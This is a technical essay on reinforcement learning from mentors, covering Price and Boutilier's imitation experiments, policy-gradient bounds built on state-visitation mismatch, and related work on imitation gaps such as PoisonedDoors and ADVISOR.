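Price and Boutilier accept that a mentor can bias an observer towards a suboptimal policy, but they doubt that this does much harm. When a problem is hard enough to make a mentor worthwhile, they see no reason to expect an unaided learner to find a better policy. They add that even a suboptimal mentor shows the observer a solution that works, which for many practical purposes is better than having none.

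This reply fails in the original two-prize example because the unaided learner is about twice as likely to find the larger prize. But the example is very easy. An unaided learner always finds some prize on its first trip, so it has little need for a mentor.

Adding k squares before each prize makes the problem harder. On each added square, one action leads forward and the other ends the trip with no reward, and the learner doesn't know in advance which is which. The observer has seen the mentor cross the squares before the smaller prize and can match those moves to reach it. It has no information about the squares before the larger prize.

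To find the larger prize, the observer must first make its two random choices and then guess correctly on all k added squares, each of which halves its chance. The unaided learner must also guess correctly k times, so its chance of reaching either prize on a given trip is 1/2ᵏ until it has succeeded once.

The table shows the chances over 1,000 trips. The average prize is the average size of the prize on the route the learner prefers at the end, counting zero if it hasn't found one.

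| Added squares | Unaided learner finds a prize | Unaided learner finds the larger prize | Observer finds the larger prize | Average prize, unaided | Average prize, observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 32% | 15% | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 100% | 25% | 0.5% | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 62% | 16% | 0.02% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.02% | less than 0.0001% | 0.001 | 1.00 |

With 20 added squares, Price and Boutilier are right for practical purposes. The unaided learner almost certainly finds nothing in 1,000 trips, while the observer can collect the prize of 1 from the beginning. The mentor makes the observer even less likely to find the larger prize, but the observer would have had almost no chance of finding it alone.

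With five added squares, they are wrong. The unaided learner is almost certain to find a prize within 1,000 trips, and it has a 25% chance of finding the larger one. The mentor helps the observer find its first prize an average of 32 trips sooner, but reduces its chance of finding the larger one to 0.5%.

With ten, the answer depends on what the designer wants. The unaided learner is about a thousand times as likely as the observer to find the larger prize, but it has a 38% chance of ending with nothing and does worse on average.

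However long the routes are, the unaided learner's chance of eventually finding the larger prize doesn't fall below 25%. Until it finds a prize, all its estimates are zero, so it chooses at random and heads for the larger prize on one trip in four, whatever the length of the route. The first prize it finds therefore has a 25% chance of being the larger one. The observer never has this period of unbiased search, and its chance of ever finding the larger prize keeps halving as the routes grow.

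The reply therefore depends on how many trips the learners get. With 20 added squares and a million trips instead of 1,000, the unaided learner would have a 61% chance of finding any prize and a 15% chance of finding the larger one. In the harder versions of the example, its average result overtakes the observer's once its chance of finding any prize exceeds about 80%. If the larger prize were worth more than 2, the unaided learner would overtake the observer sooner.

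It also depends on how the unaided learner searches. The learner in the example may repeat a move that has already ended a trip without reward, because it values that move and an untried one equally. A learner that preferred untried moves would fail on at most k trips before crossing k added squares. Even 20 squares would then be easy, and the reply would fail again.

Price and Boutilier's experiments give the reply some support. In the 25-by-25 maze, a designer who stopped the unaided learner after 20,000 steps would have had no usable policy. But the learner did reach the goal later, and according to their 1999 paper the maze had only one solution, so the experiment couldn't show whether an unaided learner would have found a better route than the mentor's.

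The maze with the scenic route did have a better alternative, the shortcut, and the unaided learner's much lower goal rate there supports the claim that unaided learners often settle for a mediocre policy too. The comparison would have been a harder test for the observer if its mentor had taken the scenic route.

Price and Boutilier conclude that the designer mainly has to decide how much the observer should explore beyond what it needs to reproduce the mentor's policy, rather than whether it should follow a mentor. They suggest that the exploration rate should depend partly on how strongly the observer believes the mentor's policy is good enough. In the two-prize example, the observer would need some reason to doubt the mentor before it explored more, and repeatedly watching the mentor collect the prize of 1 doesn't provide one.

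## What can be proved when the mentor skips the states that matter?

In the two-prize example, the observer missed the larger prize because it hardly ever reached the square next to that prize. Several theorems about other kinds of learner also depend on how often training reaches the states an optimal policy would visit. Most of them don't mention mentors, but they still apply if the learner starts from a copy of the mentor's policy or begins its trips in states the mentor has reached, because the mentor's route then determines where the learner trains.

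### Comparing where two policies go

A policy's *state-visitation distribution* gives the share of time an agent following it spends in each state, with later moves counting for less:

d(s) = (1 − γ) [Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + …]

Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t moves, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The *mismatch ratio* compares the optimal policy's shares, d*, with the shares in training:

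M = the largest value of d*(s) / d(s) over all states s

Suppose five squares in a row lead to a prize. On each square, one action leads on and the other ends the trip with nothing. The optimal policy always moves on. One mentor chooses at random, and another moves on from the first two squares but always ends its trip on the third. With γ = 0.9, the shares are:

| Square | Optimal policy | Random mentor | Ratio | Mentor that stops on square 3 | Ratio |
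|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 2 | 0.090 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.020 | 4 | 0.081 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.009 | 8 | 0 | infinite |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.004 | 16 | 0 | infinite |

The rest of each policy's time falls after the trip has ended. The random mentor has a mismatch ratio of 16, and each additional square would double it. The other mentor always reaches square 3, which the random mentor reaches on only a quarter of its trips. But the other mentor's ratio is infinite because it never visits the last two squares.

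### The policy-gradient bound

Policy-gradient methods follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise the expected return fastest. They stall when the gradient is close to zero, even if the policy is far from optimal. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) bounded the remaining shortfall using the mismatch ratio. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) stated the bound in terms of the gradient.

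The proof starts from the *advantage* of an action, A(s, a), which is its action value minus the value of the state, both under the current policy. Kakade and Langford show that the shortfall is the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions, in the states the optimal policy visits:

V* − V = 1/(1 − γ) Σ d*(s) Σ π*(a | s) A(s, a)

We can check this on the office floor. Under the corridor policy that turns back in the room, opening the door has an advantage of 3.87 − 4.78 = −0.91. Continuing through the room has an advantage of 10 − 4.30 = 5.70, which is multiplied by 0.9 because it comes one move later. The total is 4.22, which equals 9.00 − 4.78.

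The gradient weights advantages by the current policy's visits instead. Let

G = 1/(1 − γ) Σ d(s) maxₐ A(s, a)

This is how fast the return would begin to rise if the policy shifted towards the best action in every state. Since d*(s) is never more than M times d(s), it follows that

V* − V ≤ M × G

A small gradient therefore guarantees a nearly optimal policy only if M is not too large. The corridor robot never enters the room, so the advantage of 5.70 there gets a weight of zero. The policy can't be improved at any other square, so G is zero. But M is infinite, so the bound puts no limit on the shortfall.

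Suppose the designer starts one training trip in ten in the room. G becomes 0.1 × 5.70 = 0.57. The optimal policy spends a share of 0.09 in the room, and training spends 0.01 there, so M is 9. The bound is therefore 5.13, and the true shortfall is 4.22. The robot also has a gradient to follow. It learns to continue to the dock, and once it does so often enough, opening the door becomes worthwhile.

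A mentor can supply such starting states. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when a guide policy makes the first moves of each trip, the learner in effect starts from an easier set of states. A guide that only walks the corridor never gets the robot to the room, so M stays infinite.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that the number of updates needed grows at most with the square of a mismatch ratio, which here compares the optimal policy's visits with the starting states. If trips start equally often on each of the ten office squares, the dock gives a reward of 1 and the designer accepts a shortfall of 0.1, their formula gives about 15 trillion updates. That limit covers even the hardest problem of this size, and a floor this simple should need far fewer.

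### A gradient too small to follow

Learning can also stall when the mismatch ratio is finite but large. In the five-square chain with a random policy, raising the probability of moving on from one square by one percentage point raises the chance of the prize by only 1/16 of a point, because the agent still has to get four other choices right. With 50 squares, the same change would raise the chance by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of a point, although a policy that always moved on would win the prize every time.

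Kakade and Langford use a chain of squares. Each square has three actions, two that move the agent back and one that moves it forward, and the agent picks at random. Leaving the first square takes three moves on average, because a backward move there changes nothing. Advancing from the second square takes nine, because the agent often falls back and has to return, and advancing from the third takes 21. Each advance takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so the expected time to cross n squares is 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) moves. With 50 squares this is about 10¹⁵ moves, while the direct route takes 49. Until the agent reaches the goal, any sensible estimate of the gradient from its own experience is zero.

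More accurate gradient estimates don't solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of H + 2 states where only one of four actions leads towards the reward, and they assume the learner knows the gradient exactly. If every action has a positive probability but the right one has less than a 1/4 chance in each state, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3) to the power H/4. For H = 1,000 this is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, yet the policy's value is at least 125 below the optimum, where the maximum possible value is 1,001. Second derivatives are just as small at that length, so methods that use the curvature of the return to escape flat regions don't help either. The theorem's constants are conservative, and its gradient bound only applies from an H of about 560, but the five-square chain shows that the effect begins at much shorter lengths.

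Learning can also create the mismatch. In another of Kakade and Langford's examples, an agent moves between two states and initially spends 20% of its time in one of them, j. It learns to stay in the other state more often, which reduces its visits to j and slows its learning there. Its share of time in j falls to as little as 10⁻⁷, and its average reward stays on a plateau for millions of time units, even though it follows the exact gradient in vanishingly small steps. A mentor that occasionally shows a useful state may therefore not be enough, because a learner that starts from a copy of the mentor's policy can learn to stop visiting that state.

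These examples show that gradient methods can fail on some problems, but not that those problems are hard for every learner. Agarwal and colleagues note that E³ and R-MAX, two algorithms that explore systematically, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

They also prove a much better result for the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales each update so that rarely visited states count as much as common ones. With exact values and a separate set of parameters for each state, this method gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, whatever the mismatch ratio. For the office floor with the same accepted shortfall, the bound is 2,000 updates instead of 15 trillion. But the theorem assumes that the learner knows the advantages even in states it almost never visits, and in practice it would have to visit those states to estimate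 them. When the learner has to approximate the advantages, the mismatch ratio multiplies the approximation error in the general bound.

### A guarantee against one-step changes

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, study a learner that can consult its teacher throughout training. They work on structured prediction, where a program makes a series of linked decisions, such as how the words in a sentence depend on one another, and receives a loss at the end. Unlike the office robot, their learner can return to the same decision and try every option. Their algorithm, Locally Optimal Learning to Search, works as follows:

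1. The learner follows its own policy to a decision point.
2. It tries each action available there.
3. It completes each attempt with the teacher's policy with probability β, or otherwise with its own, and records the final loss.
4. It trains on the recorded losses.

Their main theorem limits a weighted sum of two quantities:

β × (learner's loss − teacher's loss) + (1 − β) × (improvement still available from one-step changes) ≤ error

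A one-step change means choosing differently at one decision point and then continuing with the learned policy. The theorem adds up the possible improvement over all decision points. The error term depends on how well the learner can fit the recorded losses, and it doesn't always shrink to zero, even with unlimited data.

If the teacher is good, the learner must end up close to both the teacher's performance and a local optimum. Matching a poor teacher is of little use, so the useful part of the guarantee is then the limit on how much the learner could still gain from one-step changes. That limit loosens if the learner does much better than the teacher. For example, if β is 1/2 and the error is 0.02, a learner that only matches its teacher can have at most 0.04 left to gain from one-step changes, but one whose loss is 0.30 lower than its teacher's can have up to 0.34 left. Chang and colleagues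 therefore claim only that the learner either performs about as well as its teacher and is nearly locally optimal, or does substantially better than its teacher.

Even complete local optimality in this sense would not lead the office robot to a better policy, because the robot gains only by changing its choices at the start and in the room together.

Who completes the learner's attempts also matters. If a teacher that turns back in the room completes every attempt, opening the door is always worth 3.87, and the learner rejects it. But if the learner's own policy would continue from the room to the dock, then with β = 1/2 opening the door is worth 6.44 on average, more than the corridor's 4.78, and the learner would open it. Chang and colleagues construct a problem in which relying on the teacher to complete every attempt leaves the learner arbitrarily worse off than a one-step change would.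 In other constructed examples, letting the teacher choose which decision points the learner trains on produces a policy much worse than the teacher's, because the learner never practises recovering from its own mistakes. These proofs show only that such failures can happen.

In their experiments on sentence parsing, the learner chose its own decision points and the researchers varied who completed the attempts. The figures give the percentage of words the parser attached correctly:

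| Teacher | Teacher completes | Mixture (β = 1/2) | Learner completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary choices | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The mixture lost little even when the teacher chose arbitrarily. But an arbitrary teacher sometimes makes the right choice by accident, so the experiment doesn't test the harder case of a mentor who, like the one in the corridor, makes the same choice every time.

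### How long it can take to reach a local optimum

Even finding a local optimum can take a very long time. Chang and colleagues represent a policy for T yes-or-no decisions as a string of T bits. At each update, the learner sees the exact loss of every policy that differs from its own in one bit and moves to the best of them. They prove that for some assignments of losses, the learner must make a number of updates proportional to 2ᵀ before it reaches a policy that no one-bit change can improve.

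With three decisions, the learner might go from 000 to 001, 011, 111 and finally 110. It can't take the shortcut from 000 to 110 through 010, because it chose 001 over 010 at its first update. More generally, by always moving to the best neighbour, the learner rules out the other neighbours of every policy it leaves. So no two policies on its path are neighbours unless one directly follows the other. The length of the longest such path grows in proportion to 2ᵀ.

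This result concerns only worst cases. The proof uses losses designed to force the learner along the path, and Chang and colleagues note that the construction doesn't work for a loss that just counts wrong decisions. The result still shows that a bad starting policy can cause problems even for a designer who would settle for a local optimum.

### Covering states without choosing well in them

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for a learner that takes over from a guide partway through an episode. The guarantee assumes that at every time step, the optimal policy is at most C times as likely as the guide to be in any given state. States with the same features count as one state.

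The assumption places no condition on the guide's actions. Suppose a guide enters the office room on one trip in ten and always turns back. It does worse than the corridor mentor, but its C is 10 if we ignore the dock, where the robot has no more choices to make. The corridor mentor's C is infinite, so the guarantee applies only to the guide that performs worse.

Uchendu and colleagues describe a combination lock, where the agent earns a reward only if it chooses correctly between two actions H times in a row. An ε-greedy learner whose values all start at zero needs at least 2ᴴ attempts on average to see the reward once. This is a worst case for learners that explore at random. With a guide that meets the assumption, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with H for a fixed C. For an ε-greedy learner with a table of states, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to C divided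 by the cube root of the number of attempts, so if C doubles, keeping the same bound takes eight times as many attempts.

With a poor guide, C can itself grow exponentially in H, which brings back the exponential growth. A guide that chooses at random on the combination lock reaches the last decision with probability (1/2)^(H − 1), so C is at least 2^(H − 1).

The proof covers a simplified method. The learner improves its last decision first and works backwards, updating only the step where it takes over from the guide. With a corridor guide, the learner would never update its decision in the room, so it would still turn back after opening the door. Uchendu and colleagues used a version based on Q-learning in their experiments and conjecture that it can work when the assumption only partly holds, but they leave the analysis to future work.

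*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) drops the coverage assumption for learners that work from a fixed record and can't collect more data. It shows that, in certain settings, updating values cautiously finds approximately the best policy among the states and actions the record covers, so if the record covers only the corridor, the learner will follow the corridor.

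### Imperfect demonstrations without a reward

*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for a learner that acts in its environment but never sees the true reward. The learner has a limited set of demonstrations from a possibly suboptimal expert. Its objective combines matching the expert with a bonus for moves whose results are poorly predicted by a model trained on the demonstrations. A separate bonus encourages it to collect data where it is still uncertain.

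The theorem shows that the learner's *regret*, its total shortfall from the best policy for this combined objective, grows more slowly than the number of trips. The average shortfall per trip therefore approaches zero. The theorem doesn't show that the learner approaches the optimal policy for the true reward or outperforms the expert. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the bonus helps the learner outperform the expert, which it did in their experiments on Atari games and simulated movement tasks.

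On the office floor, such a bonus could lead the robot through the door, because a model trained on corridor trips would probably predict the room badly. The bonus would be just as large if the room were a dead end, since the learner sees no reward that could distinguish a useful room from a useless one.

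## Which mentor behaviours mislead an observer most?

The corridor mentor misleads the robot by never showing it the room. Other mentors do harm by making some squares look better than they are or by using moves the observer can't copy. None of the mentors in this section chooses its behaviour in order to mislead.

### Repeating one narrow path

The mentors in Price and Boutilier's experiments followed almost the same route on every trip, so an observer gets good estimates on the route and none beside it. On an 18-move route across their 10-by-10 grid, where 10% of moves go in an unintended direction, about 85% of trips include at least one such move. If such a move takes the observer outside the augmented region, it does no better than an unaided learner until it gets back. It has a good chance of returning if it can reverse its moves, but otherwise it may have to wait for the next trip.

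Price and Boutilier found that mentors gave broader guidance when they sometimes acted at random, or when the environment was moderately noisy, because they then visited more states. Price and Boutilier give no figures for this.

On the office floor, a less consistent mentor could reveal the door. Suppose the mentor sometimes wanders into the room, and from there it goes on to the dock 30% of the time and turns back 70% of the time. The robot knows that going east from the start leads to the room, but it has never tried going east from there. The augmented backup averages over the mentor's moves, so the robot's estimates are

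V(room) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.9 × V(start)

V(start) = 0.9 × V(room)

which gives 6.93 for the room and 6.24 for the start. The corridor is worth only 4.78, so the robot opens the door. It would do so for any mentor that continued to the dock more than about 18% of the time.

Once inside, the robot may copy the wrong move, because the mentor usually turns back. Turning back gets a matching score of 0.36, where lower is closer, and even an action the robot knew would lead to the dock would get 1.20. The robot can therefore shuttle between the start and the room until a random action takes it to the dock. Price and Boutilier acknowledge in a footnote that their matching rule can mislead an observer whose mentor acts at random. The trap is mild here, because the robot needs only one random action to escape and gets a chance every second move.

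The narrow-path problem is more serious for a clone, which learns only from the mentor's record. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) trained autopilots on the logs of people using a flight simulator. As *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes, three people each flew the same seven-stage plan from take-off to landing 30 times, which produced about 90,000 recorded control actions. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot, with a decision tree for each of four controls in each stage.

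Price and Boutilier report that in the 1992 work, highly trained mentors who followed an optimal policy and covered few states produced less reliable clones than mentors who made more mistakes. A pilot who never drifts off course leaves no record of how to recover. Bain and Sammut add that training with noise makes a clone more robust, but only to some extent. Price and Boutilier also cite Urbancic and Bratko's 1994 finding that mentors with conservative policies generally produced more reliable clones.

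In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider an expert and a clone whose actions both change smoothly with the state and involve no randomness. They prove that the clone's errors in use exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in systems where the effects of a small disturbance die away exponentially fast. The theorem doesn't cover an observer that also learns from its own reward.

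### Disagreeing over a long stretch

A mentor with different goals may follow a route that suits it and not the observer. Price and Boutilier suspected that the harm depends on how the disagreements are arranged as well as on how many there are. They call a state *disputed* if the mentor's optimal policy and the observer's choose different actions there. Their *fracture metric*, Φ, is the average distance from a disputed state to the nearest undisputed one:

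Φ = (1 / number of disputed states) × Σ (moves from each disputed state to the nearest undisputed state)

Suppose two agents disagree on 20 squares along a path. If the squares form ten separate pairs, each is one move from a square where the agents agree, and Φ is 1. If they form a single stretch, Φ is 5.5. On the office floor, the corridor mentor and the robot's best policy disagree in the room, at the start and on the two squares north of it. If the dock counts as a square where they agree, Φ is 1.5.

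The mentor's data can't guide the observer along the better route, so a long detour is harder than a short one. On a short detour, the observer soon returns to squares it has good values for, and those values spread back over the few squares it has just crossed. On a long detour, it may have to make many moves before it reaches such a square.

To test the metric, Price and Boutilier built four paths with loops. At each loop, an agent could take an upper or a lower branch of equal length. The mentor took the upper branches because its penalties were on the lower ones, but the observer's penalties were on the upper branches, so it did best on the lower ones. The loops were short in one version and took up most of the path in another. Price and Boutilier adjusted the penalties so that a generic learner needed about the same number of steps to find the best policy in every version.

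They then counted how many of ten observers found the best policy:

| Printed "exploration rate" | Φ = 0.5 | Φ = 1.7 | Φ = 3.5 | Φ = 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 70% | – | – | – |
| 0.005 | 90% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.001 | – | 80% | – | – |
| 0.0005 | – | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.0001 | – | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.00005 | – | – | – | 100% |
| 0.00001 | – | – | – | 100% |

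Price and Boutilier conclude that greater fracture requires more exploration. But they label the settings as the observer's "initial exploration rate", and success rises as those numbers fall, which would mean that observers did better by exploring less. The numbers seem most likely to be decay rates, where a smaller number means exploration falls more slowly, partly because that would fit the conclusion and partly because an observer with an initial exploration rate of 0.00001 would hardly explore at all.

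If so, the extra exploration required is large. When the exploration rate shrinks by a fraction δ at every step, the expected total number of random actions during training is the initial rate divided by δ. Observers with the least fracture reached 90% success with δ = 0.005, while those with the most reached 100% with δ = 0.00005, which allows 100 times as many random actions.

The definition doesn't quite match the results either. A disputed state is always at least one move from an undisputed one, so Φ can't be less than 1, yet the lowest value in the table is 0.5. Price and Boutilier may have averaged over all states, counting undisputed ones as zero, but they don't explain this.

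Ten runs per setting is also a small sample. With nine successes out of ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, so the difference between 90% and 100% means little. The drop from 90% to 0% at a setting of 0.005 is much too large to be chance. Price and Boutilier ran only the settings near the table's diagonal in full, though they report that samples of the others confirmed the trend.

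A designer can't use the metric to vet a mentor in advance, because calculating it requires the observer's optimal policy, which the observer is still trying to find. The metric also measures only distance, although a single disputed choice can matter more than a long stretch if it leads to a much larger reward.

### Skirting a region

A mentor that stays away from a region can lead the observer to underestimate or overestimate its value. The office robot underestimates the room because its mentor never goes there. But if an observer assumes that the mentor's move might lead to any neighbouring square, it may conclude that the mentor could reach something valuable in a place the mentor has never been.

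Price and Boutilier built an extreme case on a 10-by-10 grid. The agents start in the top left corner, and the goal in the bottom right is worth 1. Four "islands" in the middle, single squares with obstacles around them, are worth 5 each. Getting onto an island requires a diagonal move, but the agents can move only north, south, east and west, so none of them can collect the larger reward.

The observer doesn't know this at first, so it gives each of the nine squares in reach the same probability, including an island diagonally next to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, this makes the mentor's imaginary move worth at least 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.50, counting only the island. The goal is worth that much only within about six moves of it, and from the start, 18 moves away, it is worth 0.15. The islands therefore create a large area in the middle of the grid that looks better than most of the route to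 the goal.

An unaided learner quickly discovers that none of its actions leads onto an island. The observer learns the same about its own actions. But the mentor walks around the obstacles and never provides evidence about the squares next to the islands, so the imaginary move onto an island keeps its value.

Price and Boutilier compared an observer that used the confidence test with one that did not. The observer without the test consistently got stuck in the middle of the grid. The observer with the test was also drawn there, but it consistently escaped once it had enough experience to overrule its guess about the mentor. Over ten runs, it did only slightly worse than an unaided learner.

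A higher exploration rate would not have let the first observer escape permanently. Random moves might take it out of the area, but its greedy choices would lead it back, because nothing it did could lower the value of the mentor's imaginary move. Price and Boutilier list a high initial exploration rate as one of the reasons the observer was almost certain to find the trap. Exploration helps only if the observer can use the results to reject its estimate of the mentor, as the confidence test allows.

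The experiment shows that the test works in the situation it was designed for. Price and Boutilier call the layout pathological, and they chose both the islands and the mentor's path to produce the error, so the experiment doesn't show how often a mentor would cause it in an ordinary task.

### Making moves the observer cannot make

The confidence test doesn't help if the observer has plenty of accurate data about a move it can't copy. Suppose the office door now opens only for the mentor, which carries a pass and goes through the room to the dock on every trip. If the robot tries to go east from the start, it stays where it is. Its best route is therefore the corridor, which gives the start a value of 4.78.

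The augmented backup doesn't account for the pass. It gives the start a value of 9.0, because that is what the mentor's move would be worth if the robot could make it. The error spreads to the two squares north of the start, which get values of 8.10 and 7.29 because they lead back to it. If the robot wanders one or two squares up the corridor, it turns round and goes back to the door. The corridor looks at least as good as the way back only once the robot reaches the top left corner.

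Watching the mentor more makes the observer more certain of a value it can never obtain. Exploring more doesn't correct the value either, because the backup keeps the larger of the two estimates, and the mentor-based estimate is always larger. The guarantee that the observer will eventually find an optimal policy doesn't apply here, since it assumes that one of the observer's own actions has the same effect as the mentor's.

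Price and Boutilier added a *feasibility test* for this case. At each state, the observer compares the mentor's move with each of its own actions. For every possible next state s′, it divides the difference between the two estimated probabilities by a measure of their combined uncertainty:

|p(s′ | s, a) − pₘ(s′ | s)| / √((n σ² + nₘ σₘ²) / (n + nₘ))

Here n and nₘ are the numbers of times the observer and the mentor moved to s′, and σ² and σₘ² are the variances of the two estimates. If the result exceeds a threshold for any next state, the observer treats the actions as different. If all its actions differ from the mentor's move, it marks the move as infeasible and goes back to ordinary backups at that state.

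The observer must have tried its actions a minimum number of times before it applies the test, or it could reject a move before it had looked for a way to make it. Suppose it has seen the mentor reach a neighbouring square on 90 out of 100 moves, and it starts with one imaginary count for each of nine squares. The threshold for rejection is about 13 if the designer accepts a 5% chance of a false rejection, divides it among the nine squares and uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. An action the observer has tried 30 times without reaching that square scores about 23. But an action it has never tried scores about 20, which is also above the threshold, because the mentor's data dominate the measure of uncertainty.

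Until it has enough data to test whether it can copy the mentor, the observer assumes that it can. Price and Boutilier describe this assumption as self-correcting because, if it makes a state look too good, the observer keeps returning there and collects the data it needs for the test.

#### The different-action grid

Price and Boutilier tested learners that lacked some of the mentor's moves, using an empty 10-by-10 grid. The mentor could move north, south, east and west, while the learners could move north, south, north-east and south-west. To move east, a learner had to go north-east and then south. Its shortest route from corner to corner therefore took 27 moves instead of the mentor's 18, so it could not reach the goal as often as the mentor.

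The observer with the feasibility test learned the best available route much faster than an unaided learner. The observer without the test occasionally reached the goal early in training but often "locked up" as it tried to make moves it didn't have. It never got stuck permanently, because 5% of all actions had a random effect and there were no obstacles to trap it. The unaided learner started more slowly but easily overtook the observer without the test in the long run, so that observer would have been better off with no mentor.

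The results were similar when all the agents had the same four actions but obstacles blocked the mentor's route for the learners only. In a harder version, obstacles covered all but two squares of the mentor's path. The observer with the test built its own route alongside the blocked one and did slightly better than the unaided learner. The observer without the test got stuck around a doorway where the mentor's high values were within reach but a wall blocked the mentor's next step. Price and Boutilier note that it would have found the goal if its exploration rate had fallen more slowly, but would still have done worse than the observer with the test.

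#### The river crossing

An observer that rejects an infeasible move can also lose a good route. If the mentor's move was the only known link between a state and a later reward, the state's value collapses once the observer stops using that move. The observer then has no reason to explore in that direction, even if it could reach the same place in two or three moves of its own.

Price and Boutilier's remedy is *k-step repair*. After it rejects a move, the observer checks whether it already knows a way to rejoin the mentor's path within k moves, which they call a bridge. If it doesn't, it keeps the mentor's value for the time being and searches for one:

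1. From the state where the mentor's move failed, it takes k² random steps, which leave it about k steps away on average.
2. If it meets the mentor's path beyond the gap, it has a bridge and can stop using the mentor's move.
3. If it fails n times, it gives up and ignores the mentor at that state.

The limit on attempts, n, matters because there may be no bridge. Price and Boutilier suggest that on a grid with little noise, n should be more than 8k − 4, which is roughly enough attempts to cover the edge of the area within k steps. If n is very large, the observer can spend so long searching that it does worse than a learner without a mentor.

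The repair experiment used a grid where a river three squares wide separates the start from the goal. Each step in the river carries a penalty of 0.2 and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so a direct crossing incurs a total penalty of 0.6. The mentor walks along the bank and then crosses by moving east, an action the observer can't take.

The mentor's high values led both observers into the river, where they lost reward early on. The observer without repair then decided that the mentor's move was infeasible and avoided the river from then on, which kept it from reaching the goal. The observer with repair kept searching near the mentor's path and losing reward until it found a bridge, and then quickly learned the best policy. The unaided learner found the goal in only one of ten runs, so the mentor still helped the observer with repair.

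Without repair, the observer ended up in a local optimum because it had learned that crossing the river was penalised and had discarded the only evidence that the far side was worth reaching. Price and Boutilier note that a long, optimistic period of exploration could have led it to cross. More exploration would have helped here, but only because the feasibility test had already removed the inflated value.

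A single move that the observer could not make was enough to stop value from reaching it. Price and Boutilier suggest that many differences in ability scattered across a problem could interrupt the flow of value throughout, while differences confined to one block would leave the rest connected. In the fracture experiment, however, longer stretches of disagreement were harder for the observer than short ones. There it could make every move on both branches and only had to find out which branch was better.

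### Acting on information the observer lacks

A mentor may have the same actions as the observer but choose among them using information the observer doesn't have. Price and Boutilier cite a 1997 result by Scheffer, Greiner and Darken that learning from a perfect oracle can be disastrous in such cases. The oracle may take actions that are safe only because of what it can see, and the learner is drawn to copy them when a safer policy would suit it better.

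Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and its copy the *imitation gap*. They illustrate it with a task called PoisonedDoors, in which the student faces N doors. The first is locked with a code that stays the same in every episode. Entering the correct code earns a reward of 1, and a wrong code earns nothing. The other doors open without a code. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the rest hide −2, but the good door changes at random each episode.

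The student can't tell which of these doors is good. If it opens one at random, its expected reward is

−2 (N − 3) / (N − 1)

which is −0.67 with four doors. Its best policy is therefore to learn the code and collect 1 every time. The teacher knows where the 2 is and always opens that door.

A student that copies the teacher sees the teacher open each unlocked door equally often, so it learns to pick one of them at random. It never learns to use the locked door, because the teacher never goes there. Weihs and colleagues prove more generally that if several states look the same to the student, a perfect copy gives each action the average probability that the teacher gives it across those states.

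#### The cost of averaging

Weihs and colleagues give another example, in which the averaged policy is slow instead of dangerous. An agent starts in the middle of a line that extends N squares in each direction, and the goal is at one end. The teacher sees the whole line and walks straight to the goal. The student sees only i squares in each direction. Its best policy is to pick a direction, walk until it can see the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there.

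Since the teacher goes left in half the episodes and right in the other half, the copy moves left or right with equal probability at every step until one of the ends comes into view. A random walk takes (N − i)² steps on average to get that far, so the copy's average total is (N − i)² + N steps. With N = 10 and i = 1, that is 91 steps. The best policy for a student with the same sight takes 19 on average, and the teacher takes 10.

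In a two-dimensional version of this task, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see. For each combination, they trained 25 students to imitate the teacher and tested each student on 200 episodes. Students did better when the teacher's range of sight was closer to their own. A teacher that sees less can therefore be more useful to copy, even though it takes longer to reach the goal.

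#### Results with learning from reward

Copying the teacher can still hurt the student after it starts learning from reward. In PoisonedDoors, a student that has copied the teacher must unlearn its preference for the unlocked doors and then enter the right code by chance. Weihs and colleagues conclude that copying the teacher first is strictly worse than not copying it.

They compared groups of training methods on this task and on LavaCrossing, where the student has to cross a grid with streams of lava in it. In two variants of LavaCrossing, a switch affects the student but makes no difference to the teacher's directions. The table gives the expected reward, and the maximum in LavaCrossing is 1:

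| Training method | PoisonedDoors | LavaCrossing | With a faulty switch | With a one-time switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Imitation and reward | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Methods using recorded demonstrations | −0.09 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In the standard version of LavaCrossing, the learner failed without the teacher and performed almost perfectly with it. With either switch, the usual methods of using the same kind of teacher barely helped.

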